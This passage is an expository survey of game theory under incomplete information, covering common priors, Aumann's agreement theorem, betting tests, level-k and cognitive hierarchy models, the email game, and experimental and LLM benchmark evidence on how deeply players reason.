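The first row starts with a weight of 2. In the first case, Alice's ratio of 0.4 to 0.6 gives the second row a weight of 3. Bob's even odds give the third row the same weight, and Alice's even odds give it to the fourth. Bob's other type, which links the fourth row back to the first, gives "fast" 0.4 and "slow" 0.6. This also requires the fourth row to have a weight of 3, so the beliefs pass the test. The common prior is 2/11 for the situation in the first row and 3/11 for each of the others.

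In the second case, the route down the table gives the last row a weight of 2, but Bob's lower estimate still requires 3, so there is no common prior. Alice thinks Bob's estimate is unrelated to the runner's speed. If they shared a prior, Bob would think so too, and his impression couldn't lower his estimate from 0.5 to 0.4.

*From posteriors to priors via cycles* (Rodrigues-Neto, 2009) proves that, in general, each such loop gives one equation, and the beliefs can come from a common prior exactly when all the equations hold.

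Without the requirement that every type have positive prior probability, the earlier disagreement between Alice and Bob would pass the test. Bob believed it was common knowledge that the runner was slow, while Alice thought the runner was fast and understood Bob's view perfectly. A prior that puts all its weight on Bob and the Alice he imagines matches the beliefs of Bob and that imagined Alice. It gives the real Alice probability zero, so it places no condition on what she believes. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) re-examines how to define a prior properly, even for finite models.

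### Aumann's agreement theorem

For some disagreements, the modeller doesn't need to check any loops. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives "fast" a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.3. Let *S* contain the actual situation, every situation that Alice or Bob considers possible in it, every situation that either considers possible in those, and so on.

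1. *S* consists of whole groups of situations that Alice can't tell apart. In each group her probability of "fast" is 0.8, so the runner is fast in 0.8 of the group's prior probability.
2. Adding up the groups gives *p*(fast and *S*) = 0.8 *p*(*S*).
3. *S* also consists of whole groups that Bob can't tell apart, so *p*(fast and *S*) = 0.3 *p*(*S*).
4. Since *p*(*S*) is positive, 0.8 would have to equal 0.3.

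The theorem allows some disagreements between people who know each other's views. In an example of Aumann's, put here in baseball terms, there are four equally likely situations, and the runner is fast in the first and fourth. Alice can tell only whether they are in the first two or the last two, and Bob can tell only whether they are in the fourth. In the first situation, Alice's probability of "fast" is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's number. But Bob thinks they may be in the third situation, where Alice wouldn't know whether his number was 1/3 or 1, so their numbers aren't common knowledge and can differ.

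Talking can remove a disagreement that comes from different information. Aumann imagines two people who consider every bias of a coin equally likely and who each privately see one toss. One sees heads and gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, while the other sees tails and gives it 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If they don't know how many tosses the other has seen, one exchange may not be enough, but they can keep announcing their revised numbers until the numbers match. So if Alice and Bob have talked openly for a long time and still give 0.8 and 0.3, a modeller has reason to doubt that they share a prior.

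Disagreement may also have causes other than different information. Aumann pointed out that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies several unstated assumptions in the proof of Aumann's agreement theorem, including that the agents commonly know what the prior is and that everyone updates it by conditioning.

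### The betting test

If it is common knowledge that Alice gives "fast" probability 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.3, they can both expect to profit from a bet. Bob sells Alice a ticket for 0.55 that pays 1 if the runner is fast. She expects to gain 0.8 − 0.55 = 0.25. He expects to pay out 0.3, so he also expects to gain 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.25.

With a common prior, this couldn't be common knowledge. The bet would have to be profitable on average for both of them over the situations in *S*, under the same distribution, but whatever one wins, the other loses.

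Bets can also reveal inconsistencies that the agreement theorem misses. The second case in the table is a version of an example by the economist Faruk Gul, which Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, use to make this point. Apart from events that are certain to happen or certain not to, there is no event for which both managers' probabilities are common knowledge, so Aumann's theorem finds nothing wrong. Bonanno and Nehring's solution is a ticket whose value also depends on what Bob believes:

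| Speed | Bob's probability of "fast" | Ticket pays |
|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.4 | 0 |
| fast | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| slow | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.4 | 0.20 |

Alice values the ticket at 0.11 whether she knows the runner is fast (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.22) or slow (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20). Bob values it at 0.12 whether he has the lower estimate (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.20) or the higher one (0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.02). If Alice sells it to him for 0.115, it is common knowledge that each expects to gain 0.005. The same sale fails in the first case, which has a common prior, because when Alice knows the runner is fast, she values the ticket at 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 and won't sell it for 0.115.

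Stephen Morris, Yossi Feinberg and Dov Samet proved general versions of this result in the 1990s. A finite type space has a common prior exactly when there is no bet that every agent, whatever their type, expects to profit from. A bet here sets each agent's gain or loss in each situation, and in each situation these add up to zero across the agents. They can depend on the agents' beliefs as well as on facts, and the agents care only about their expected winnings.

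Samet's proof is geometric. Mixing the beliefs of Alice's types in all possible proportions gives the set of priors she could have had, and Bob's set is constructed in the same way. A common prior is a point in both sets. If the sets don't overlap, a flat surface separates them, and the equation of that surface gives the payments of a bet. In Gul's example, the ticket is worth 0.11 under every prior Alice could have had and 0.12 under every prior Bob could have had.

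This version of the theorem allows a prior that gives some types probability zero. To require positive probability for every type, the modeller must also rule out bets that no type expects to lose and at least one expects to win. In the earlier example with an imaginary Alice, the real Alice would accept a ticket that pays her if she is the real one and the runner is fast. Bob thinks the ticket can't pay out, so he expects to lose nothing by giving it to her.

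The betting test is calculated from beliefs that the modeller has written down. Watching whether people actually bet is less reliable. Morris shows in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* that if two people have different priors and each has private information, there can be a range of odds at which neither will take either side of a bet. If Bob is eager to sell, for example, Alice may suspect that he has seen the runner limping. A refusal to bet is therefore weak evidence of a common prior.

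### Should a model require a common prior?

Harsanyi argued that people's probabilities should differ only when their information differs. As Aumann puts the argument, people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. In 1976 Aumann was cautious about this view, noting that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. That could count against Harsanyi, though these people may suspect each other of bias.

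Aumann (1987) later relied on the assumption in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* to argue that correlated equilibrium follows from a Bayesian view of the world. In a correlated equilibrium, players' actions can depend on private signals that are correlated with one another.

*Why Common Priors* (Hanson, 2001) offers a different argument, based on where priors come from. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that they were just as likely to have ended up with each other's priors as with their own. Hanson proves that their priors must then be the same. So if their priors differ, they must disagree about how they got them. For example, Alice may think that her years as a coach gave her better instincts, while Bob thinks they made her too optimistic.

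*Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) shows that people can keep disagreeing however much evidence they share if they are unsure how to interpret it. This challenges economists' more common assumption that enough shared experience will bring people to agree. For example, if Alice thinks a runner's record depends mostly on his speed and Bob thinks it depends mostly on the catchers he has faced, they can watch the same games and still disagree.

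Morris objects that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't require common priors. In Leonard Savage's version, each person's choices reveal both their utilities and their probabilities, and neither has to match anyone else's. Economists therefore need a reason to assume that people share prior probabilities while letting their utilities differ.

A common argument for assuming that agents share a prior is that a model with different priors could explain anything. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* discusses Morris's reply that this is not so. For instance, Ziv Hellman has proved a version of Aumann's theorem for priors that are close but not necessarily identical. If the agents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must also be close.

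Gul makes a more basic criticism in a 1998 article, which World Scientific reprinted as *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023). He considers two readings of Aumann's model. On the first, the situations are just a way of writing down what the players believe now. There was no earlier time when they knew nothing, so it is unclear what a shared prior would mean. On the second, there was such a time, and the players already had beliefs about everything, including their own later actions. Gul considers this un-Bayesian, and he sees no good reason to assume that everyone's beliefs were the same then.

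Aumann replied in the same year that a common prior is still meaningful without an earlier stage, because it can be stated as a condition on the players' present beliefs. The betting theorem gives one such condition. Bonanno and Nehring develop this answer most fully for two agents, where a common prior amounts to agreement on every aspect of their beliefs that is common knowledge. With three or more agents, the bets involve a different payment for each person, and Bonanno and Nehring concede that it's less clear whether the condition makes sense without an imagined earlier stage.

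This answers the first half of Gul's criticism, since a modeller can say exactly what a common prior requires of Alice and Bob today. It doesn't show that violating this requirement would be irrational. If they both accept the bet at 0.55, each expects to profit, and neither is making a mistake given their own beliefs.

### What a few orders of belief can reveal

Nobody can ask Alice and Bob about every order of their beliefs. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) shows that a finite number of orders can reveal very little about whether they have a common prior.

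In his example, it is common knowledge that one person gives an event probability 2/3 and the other gives it 1/3. Let the event be that the runner is fast, and let Alice be the first person. This disagreement fails the betting test. But a modeller can reproduce its first two orders of belief with a common prior by making numbered copies of "fast" and "slow". There are eight situations, all equally likely. The managers can't tell apart the situations within each of these groups:

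| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | fast 1, fast 2, slow 1 | fast 3, fast 4, slow 2 | slow 3, slow 4 |
| Bob | fast 1, slow 1, slow 2 | fast 2, slow 3, slow 4 | fast 3, fast 4 |

Suppose they are in "fast 1". Alice gives "fast" a probability of 2/3 and Bob gives it 1/3. Bob gives it 1/3 in every situation that Alice considers possible, so she is certain of his probability. He is certain of hers for the same reason. The difference appears only at the third order. Alice thinks they may be in "fast 2". In that situation, Bob would think they might be in "slow 3", where Alice would know that the runner was slow.

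To match *N* orders, Lipman uses 2ᴺ copies of each speed. The managers who know the speed for certain then move further from the actual situation, but they never disappear, and their presence stops the disagreement from being common knowledge.

He proved that such a model exists for every finite *N* exactly when the original beliefs meet what he calls weak consistency, which requires it to be common knowledge that nobody gives positive probability to an event to which someone else gives zero. Equivalently, the agents could have had different priors but must have started out considering the same situations possible. The theorem covers models with finitely many situations. Lipman (2009) found that models with an infinite list of situations must meet a further condition, which limits how differently the agents' probabilities can shrink along the list.

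The managers' open disagreement violates weak consistency, because Alice is certain that the runner is fast and Bob is certain that he is slow. Alice's second-order belief is enough to show this, since no common prior could make her certain both that the runner is fast and that Bob considers this impossible. But if Alice gave "fast" a probability of 0.999 and Bob gave it 0.001, no finite number of orders of belief would be enough to show the violation.

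Someone who can ask about only a few orders of belief can therefore reject a common prior if the answers show, at any order they cover, that one agent thinks another may be certain of something false. Alice ruling out something Bob considers possible isn't enough, because she may have timed the runner. If the answers show no such suspicion, they fit both a model with a common prior and one without. Asking about a few more orders doesn't help, because the two models can always differ at the next one.

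The choice between those models may still affect the predictions. Lipman warns that people whose beliefs match to a high order can behave very differently. Alice, for example, held in one case and stole in another, although her first six orders of belief were the same in both. *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability* (Gossner and Veiel, 2026) cites a related 2006 result by Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris, which shows that finite models with a common prior can't approximate every possible type if closeness means similar behaviour across all games.

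### Changing the payoffs instead of the beliefs

Myerson's conversion of inconsistent beliefs into consistent ones works because an expected payoff is a sum of payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If the modeller halves a probability and doubles the matching payoff, their product stays the same.

Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice assigns "fast" a probability of 0.8 and Bob assigns it 0.3. The modeller can assign both of them 0.5 instead and multiply each manager's payoff in each case by that manager's real probability for the case, divided by 0.5.

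| | Factor if the runner is fast | Factor if he is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 |

If Alice steals and Bob doesn't pitch out, she originally expects 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. After the conversion, her payoffs for this outcome are 6.4 with a fast runner and 0.8 with a slow one, so she still expects 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 3.6. Both managers' expected payoffs stay the same for every pair of actions, so their best responses don't change. With several types, the modeller converts each type's payoffs separately. The new prior can be any distribution that gives a positive probability to every situation that any type considers possible.

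The new payoffs no longer describe what the managers want. With a fast runner, Alice gains 6.4 and Bob loses only 2.4 from the same outcome, although their interests are directly opposed. The conversion also hides their willingness to bet, because two managers who both gave "fast" a probability of 0.5 would not trade the ticket at 0.55. To restore the trade, the modeller would also have to rescale the ticket, so that it paid Alice 1.6 and cost Bob 0.6 when the runner was fast.

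*Rationality Requires Common Priors* notes that if this kind of rescaling makes it harmless to assume common priors, it also makes it harmless to assume different priors. Probabilities and utilities mean different things, and modellers usually can't trade one for the other. Still, the rescaling shows that an observer can't tell from choices in a single game whether two people disagree about the facts or just want different things. To find out, the observer needs independent evidence about their payoffs.

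### Keeping or dropping the common prior

If the type space passes the test, the modeller can use a common prior to write the same beliefs more concisely. A common prior is also the natural choice when the modeller knows what each agent has observed. If only Alice has timed the runner, for example, it also lets Bob learn from what she does.

If the type space fails the test, a modeller who insists on a common prior has to change the model. Suppose again that it is common knowledge that Alice assigns probability 0.8 to "fast" and Bob assigns it 0.3. In equilibrium, Bob then pitches out with probability 0.53 and Alice steals with probability 0.23. If the modeller averages their beliefs and assigns both of them 0.55, the pitch-out rate falls by about a quarter, to 0.40, and the steal rate rises to 0.26.

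Lipman's construction keeps both first-order beliefs, but the disagreement is no longer common knowledge, and the model needs extra types that perhaps nobody believes in. Myerson's construction keeps the behaviour but makes the payoffs meaningless outside this game. When the managers have seen the same evidence and openly disagree about it, separate beliefs are simpler and more accurate. They cause a problem later, when the modeller has to solve the game. Foxabbott and colleagues argue that the usual equilibria are often unrealistic without a common prior.

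The modeller often knows only the first two or three orders of belief, and both kinds of model fit them. It then makes sense to build one of each and compare the actions they predict. If the predictions match, the modeller can keep whichever model is easier to work with. If they differ, the prediction depends on beliefs that nobody has measured, and the modeller should report both.

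## Stopping at a finite depth, and choosing the depth

A modeller who uses a loop of types assumes something about every order of belief, but rarely knows more than the first two or three. The alternative is to end the hierarchy after a chosen number of levels, called the depth, and give the lowest level a fixed rule of behaviour that involves no further beliefs. The modeller can then solve the model without searching for an equilibrium, by working out what the lowest level does, finding the best response to it, and repeating this at each level up to the real agent. Influence diagrams of depth *k* and planning models with finitely nested beliefs use this method, which is called recursive best response.

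### The Recursive Modeling Method

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995), in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*, describe a method of this kind, which they first developed for coordinating robots in a nuclear reactor. An agent starts with its own payoff matrix and assigns probabilities to alternative models of each other agent. An intentional model treats the other agent as rational and gives it a payoff matrix and its own models of everyone else. A sub-intentional model predicts the other agent's behaviour without attributing any reasoning to it, as one would for a piece of furniture. A no-information model gives every action the same probability. Only intentional models lead to a further level. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee argue that an agent's finite knowledge must run out at some level, so every branch of nested models eventually ends.

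In their example, two robots are surveying a dangerous site. An observation from point P1 is worth 2 and one from P2 is worth 4. Both robots benefit from all the information gathered, but each pays only for its own travel. Reaching P1 costs Robot 1 a payoff of 1 and reaching P2 costs it 2, while for Robot 2 the costs are the other way round. These are Robot 1's payoffs:

| | Robot 2 goes to P1 | Robot 2 goes to P2 | Robot 2 stays put |
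|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes to P1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Robot 1 goes to P2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot 1 stays put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Trees stand between Robot 2 and P2, and Robot 1 thinks there is only a 0.1 probability that Robot 2 can see the point. It solves the model from the bottom:

1. Robot 1 knows nothing about how Robot 2 models it, so at the lowest level all of Robot 1's actions are equally likely.
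2. A Robot 2 that can't see P2 compares going to P1 with staying put. Going is worth 0 to it. Staying is worth 2 if Robot 1 goes to P1 and 0 otherwise, or 1 on average, so it stays.
3. A Robot 2 that can see P2 expects 3.67 from going there, 2 from staying and 1.33 from P1, so it goes to P2.
4. Robot 1 therefore expects Robot 2 to stay with probability 0.9 and to go to P2 with probability 0.1. Going to P1 is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, going to P2 is worth 2, and staying is worth 0.4. Robot 1 goes to P2.

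We can add a level to see whether the stopping point matters. Suppose that Robot 2, if it can see P2, expects Robot 1 to reason but to treat Robot 2 as unpredictable. Robot 2 then expects Robot 1 to go to P2, so Robot 2 would get only 3 from going there too, compared with 4 from either alternative. This changes Robot 1's prediction of Robot 2, but Robot 1 should still go to P2, which is now worth 2.1 to it if Robot 2 is equally likely to choose either alternative.

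Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee defend the no-information model by considering what an infinite hierarchy would contain below the level where knowledge ends. Every possible type would be equally likely at each of those levels, so they would add no information and a uniform distribution would summarise them. But a uniform distribution depends on how the modeller lists the actions. If Alice has no information about Bob, the model gives a pitch-out probability of 0.5. With a fast runner, Alice should steal when that probability is below 2/3, so here she should steal. If the modeller lists three varieties of pitch-out as separate actions, the probability rises to 0.75 and she should hold.

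### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

Economists began using a similar recursion in the mid-1990s to describe how people actually play. In level-k models, a level-0 player doesn't reason about other players. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

The standard illustration is a guessing game. Everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50. A level-1 player guesses 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. In general, a level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, which no finite level reaches.

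A level-k player is certain that everyone else stops exactly one step before she does. The cognitive hierarchy model, which dates from the early 2000s, gives her more varied opponents. Let *f*ₗ be the true share of players at level *l*. A level-k player believes that the share at each lower level is

*g*ₖ(*l*) = *f*ₗ / (*f*₀ + *f*₁ + … + *f*ₖ₋₁).

A level-*l* player knows the relative shares of the levels below hers, but assumes that no other player is at her level or higher. The shares usually follow a Poisson distribution, *f*ₗ = e^(−τ) τˡ / *l*!, where τ is the average level. If τ is 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

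| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The level-k guesses approach 0, but the cognitive hierarchy guesses never fall below about 22.3 because even the deepest player expects to meet many shallow ones. A modeller using the cognitive hierarchy can therefore stop at level 3 or 4 here and lose little.

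Both models always produce a prediction. Novikov and colleagues point out that the resulting "reflexive equilibrium" is unusual because the players' actions are generally not best responses to what the others actually do. For example, when two level-2 players meet, each is wrong about the other.

### What the lowest level does

Every prediction above depends on how level 0 behaves. If level-0 players choose 100 in the guessing game, levels 1 to 3 guess 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6. If they choose 20, the guesses are 13.3, 8.9 and 5.9. Inferring someone's level from a single guess also depends on what level 0 does. A guess of 22.2 indicates level 2 if level 0 averages 50, but level 1 if level 0 averages 33.3.

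In the baseball game, take a slow runner and let level-0 managers choose each action with probability 0.5:

| Level | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold | pitch out |
| 2 | hold | no pitch-out |
| 3 | steal | no pitch-out |
| 4 | steal | pitch out |
| 5 | hold | pitch out |

The pattern repeats every four levels. If a level-0 Bob pitches out only a tenth of the time, which is below Alice's threshold of 0.2, then a level-1 Alice steals, a level-2 Bob pitches out and a level-3 Alice holds. At every odd level, her action is the reverse of the one in the table.

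Random choice is the usual assumption for level 0 because it applies to any set of actions. Novikov and colleagues list alternatives, including choosing the action with the best worst case or the best possible result, and minimising regret. They also cite work in which a more realistic level-0 rule greatly improved predictions of people's choices. Some people may follow such a rule directly, and it also affects the forecasts for everyone else.

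### When the omitted orders matter

In the guessing game, level 0's influence shrinks by a third with each added level. Two modellers whose level-0 averages are as far apart as possible, at 0 and 100, will agree to within 1 after twelve levels. In the baseball game the influence never shrinks, because a best response jumps from one action to the other when the forecast crosses a threshold.

Allowing for mistakes can remove these jumps. Many versions of both models replace the best response with a quantal response, in which players make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them. The probability of an action with expected payoff *u* is proportional to e^(λ*u*), and a larger λ means fewer mistakes. With λ = 0.2 and a slow runner, Alice's chance of stealing at levels 1 to 5 is 0.35, 0.29, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.33. A modeller can stop after three levels when managers are this error-prone.

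If the agents do choose exact best responses, a modeller can use elimination to test whether the omitted orders matter. Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* restates a result by Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris that the actions surviving *k* rounds of elimination depend only on the first *k* orders of belief. If only one action is left after *k* rounds, higher-order beliefs cannot change the prediction, provided that the agents reason that far. If several are left, the rule the modeller gave to the lowest level determines the choice among them.

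### The email game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein devised the email game in 1989 to show how much higher orders of belief can matter. This version multiplies Weinstein and Yildiz's payoffs by ten and makes the messages more reliable. Alice and Bob are now allies, and each must decide whether to attack. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability, and only Alice can see which. In good conditions, they get 4 each if both attack, and a lone attacker loses 6. In bad conditions, attacking loses whatever the other does. Not attacking is worth 0.

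In good conditions, attacking is worthwhile for Alice only if she thinks the probability *p* that Bob will attack is at least 0.6, because 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) must be at least 0. The same goes for Bob. If it were common knowledge that conditions were good, both attacking would be an equilibrium, and so would both staying at home.

In good conditions, Alice's computer sends Bob a message. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 0.1 chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Neither Alice nor Bob can stop or add to the messages, and each sees only the message count on their own computer.

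1. If Alice sees bad conditions, she doesn't attack.
2. Suppose Bob has received nothing. Either conditions are bad, with prior probability 0.5, or they are good and the first message got lost, with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. He gives bad conditions a probability of 0.5/0.55, or 0.91, so he doesn't attack.
3. Suppose Alice has sent one message and received no reply. Her message got lost with probability 0.1, or Bob's reply did with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that Bob received nothing is therefore 0.1/0.19, or 0.53, and in that case he won't attack. The chance that he will is at most 0.47, which is below 0.6, so Alice doesn't attack.
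4. Suppose Bob has received one message and his reply has gone unanswered. By the same calculation, there is a 0.53 chance that his reply got lost. Alice is then in the position of step 3 and won't attack, so Bob doesn't attack either.
5. The same two probabilities recur after every further message, so nobody ever attacks.

A player whose computer has counted twenty messages knows that conditions are good, knows that the other player knows it, and so on through twenty orders, but still stays at home. More reliable equipment doesn't help, because even if only one message in a thousand gets lost, the probability in step 3 is still just above one half.

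The players would do well if they could ignore the missing replies. If Alice attacked whenever conditions were good and Bob attacked whenever he heard from her, she would average 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3 in good conditions. But when no reply arrives, she expects to lose about 1.3 by attacking, so she abandons the plan.

A modeller who records twenty orders of belief, assumes that good conditions are common knowledge from there on, and picks the better equilibrium will wrongly predict an attack. Weinstein and Yildiz also reverse the example by replacing the bad conditions with excellent ones, in which attacking is best whatever the other player does, and letting half of all messages get lost. Each player then thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other is one step further back. The players furthest back attack, and 2/3 is above the threshold of 0.6, so everyone attacks. With a loss rate of 0.1,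 the chance would be only 0.53, which is too low for attacking to spread from those players to the others.

### Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem

In 2007 Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this sensitivity is general. They assume richness, which means that for every action of every agent, some possible fact would make that action strictly best, whatever the others did. Under this assumption, for any type in a finite type space, any action that is rationalizable for it, and any number *k*, there is another type whose first *k* orders of belief are almost identical to the original type's and for which that action is the only rationalizable one.

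The proof extends the email game's construction. For two agents, the main steps are:

1. For each action, richness supplies a type that is certain of a fact making that action dominant. That type can do nothing else.
2. Suppose an action of Alice's is her only best response to some joint belief about the facts and Bob's actions. Build a new Alice who, wherever the old belief mentions one of Bob's actions, expects the type of Bob for whom that action is dominant. Her belief about the facts hasn't changed, but only one forecast of Bob is now open to her, so only one action is left.
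3. Repeat the construction with the new types in place of the dominant ones. Each repetition preserves one more order of the original beliefs.

The word "almost" in the theorem covers a small adjustment that breaks ties between equally good actions.

The baseball game lacks richness if the runner can only be fast or slow. Adding the possibility of an injured runner is enough for a remote belief about an injury to settle whether Alice steals or holds, as the earlier discussion of strategic types showed.

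Somebody who has observed only *k* orders of belief therefore can't justify a sharper prediction than rationalizability gives. Choosing an equilibrium or a rule for the lowest level sharpens the prediction only by ruling out hierarchies that fit the observations equally well. Weinstein and Yildiz also show that types with several rationalizable actions are borderline cases, because arbitrarily small changes to their beliefs can leave only one such action. They caution that this doesn't make such types improbable.

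### Doubts about other people's reasoning

The theorem assumes that the players carry out every step of elimination and take for granted that the others do too. *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) drops this assumption. In its models, players may have a finite depth of reasoning, suspect that others do, or suspect that others suspect it. Several actions can then remain rationalizable under small changes in belief, and in one class of models every strict equilibrium, where each player would do worse by switching, is robust.

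The email game gives a rough idea of why. Suppose a share *n* of players attack once they know that conditions are good, and the others reason fully. If every Alice who has sent at least two messages attacks, a Bob who has received one message and no answer to his reply expects an attack with probability 0.47 + 0.53*n*. This reaches 0.6 when *n* is about 0.24. With that many naive players, there is one equilibrium in which players attack after two or more messages and another in which only the naive players attack.

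A quarter of the population is a large share, but Heifetz and Kets prove that, in their setting, the doubt about others' depth can be arbitrarily small. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* extends the result to cases where finite reasoning is an "extremely remote rumor", for games like the attack problem in which players receive slightly noisy signals about the payoffs.

*Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*, by Weinstein, Zuazo-Garin and Germano, finds that the sensitivity remains if confidence in others' rationality stays above a certain threshold at every order, but disappears if that confidence fades to zero as the order increases. Fading confidence seems the more realistic assumption for people, who would struggle even to state a tenth-order belief.

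Another objection is that some of the alternative hierarchies are implausible. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris require a nearby model to have similar prior probabilities, not just similar beliefs once the players have their information. Under this stricter standard, the email game still has a nearby model in which nobody attacks, but no nearby model in which everybody must attack. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that the standard suits cases with a real stage before the players receive their information, whereas they are interested in players who simply have beliefs. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* objects to richness because it amounts to relaxing every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs at once, which is often a needlessly demanding test.

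To escape this problem, a modeller may have to rule out strange payoffs in the players' beliefs about each other, as well as in the game itself. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) proves a related theorem for games with several moves. The theorem holds even if the actual set of payoffs is not rich, as long as a player thinks the others consider a rich set possible, or thinks that they think so.

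### How deeply people reason

Rosemarie Nagel ran the guessing game in 1995 with groups of 15 to 18 people, who played it four times for a cash prize. When the target was two thirds of the average, first-round guesses averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22. Hardly anyone chose a number close to 0, which would have lost because the target was around 24. Guesses fell in later rounds, which could happen without deeper reasoning if people took the same one or two steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50.

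Guesses are hard to interpret because the depth they imply depends on what level 0 is assumed to do. Terri Kneeland's 2015 experiment avoided this problem by using ring games. Four players sit in a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's. The fourth player has a dominant action. Each subject played all four positions in two versions of the game. The versions differed only in the fourth player's payoffs, which made a different action dominant in each.

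A subject in the fourth position needs only to be rational to respond to the change. In the third position, he must also believe that the fourth player is rational. In the second, he must believe that the third player believes this, and the first position requires one more level of belief. Kneeland classified 93% of subjects as rational, 71% as also believing others to be rational, 44% as reaching the next order and 22% as reaching the one after that. The identification also assumes that people don't respond to payoffs too remote for their own order of reasoning.

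These figures describe behaviour in a particular setting and may not be fixed limits on how deeply people reason. Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta tested this in a 2016 paper with a version of the 11–20 game. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 tokens and receives that amount, plus a bonus for asking for exactly one token less than the opponent. The natural starting point is 20, and each step of reasoning lowers the request by one. Students tended to make lower requests when the bonus was larger and when they believed their opponents were more sophisticated. Alaoui and Penta explain this with a model that weighs the benefit of each step of reasoning against the mental effort it takes. A person may also act at level 2 because she expects a level-1 opponent, even if she could reason further.

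Adding another order of belief sometimes makes little difference to how people act. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) fits several models to experiments in which players had to coordinate with different amounts of knowledge about each other's knowledge. People coordinated about equally often with secondary knowledge and with tertiary knowledge, which is one level higher. Models in which everyone maximises expected payoff made predictions that were too extreme. A model with graded beliefs and imperfect maximisation fitted better, which suggests that coordination in real groups won't collapse completely as it does in the email game.

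### How deeply language models reason

The guessing game and its usual results are probably in language models' training data, so a good answer may come from memory. Some games also can't reveal a player's depth. In a simple bargaining game, if a level-0 player claims some of the items, level 1 claims the rest and level 2 claims the same items as level 0. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore requires every level in the tested range to have a different correct action. The baseball game doesn't meet this requirement from level 2 onward, since Alice has only two actions.

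In one game, five players are arranged in a ring. Each picks a number from 1 to 20, which counts towards their payoff. A player earns a bonus of 10 for picking exactly 3 less than their left neighbour, and a bonus of 3 for picking exactly 7 more than their right neighbour. Starting from 20, the best responses are 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. A model that only subtracts 3 is wrong at the fourth step, where it predicts 8 instead of 18.

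Zhang and Sarkar tested four models on this game and on altered versions of three known games, with correct answers at levels 1 to 10. In one condition, they described the opponent's level to the model. The table gives the range of results across the four games.

| Model | Correct level | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41–54% | 91–100% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 84–93% | 94–100% |
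| Gemma 4 31B | 71–89% | 81–97% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 87–91% | 89–100% |

Beyond level 4, Sonnet's individual best responses were correct, but it consistently stopped one level short. All four models' actions matched the beliefs they stated in their written reasoning at nearly every level.

In the other condition, the models saw 30 earlier moves by the opponent and had to infer its level. Even when the opponent made few mistakes, accuracy fell to 55–66% in the ring game, 10–18% in an auction and below 3% in a bargaining game, although it stayed above 80% in a version of the 11–20 game. Against opponents who weren't reasoning at all, the models often reasoned several levels too far. These models can follow a chain of ten best responses when told the right length, but they are much worse at judging that length from an opponent's behaviour.

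*BehaviorBench* (2026) covers 20 models, including the newer Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.6 Sol. In its version of the guessing game, the best models win only 17% of their sessions. The win rate doesn't measure depth directly, because winning depends on how many others play and how they guess. Reasoning deeper than the rest of the group hurts a model's chances as much as not reasoning deeply enough.

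### Choosing a depth

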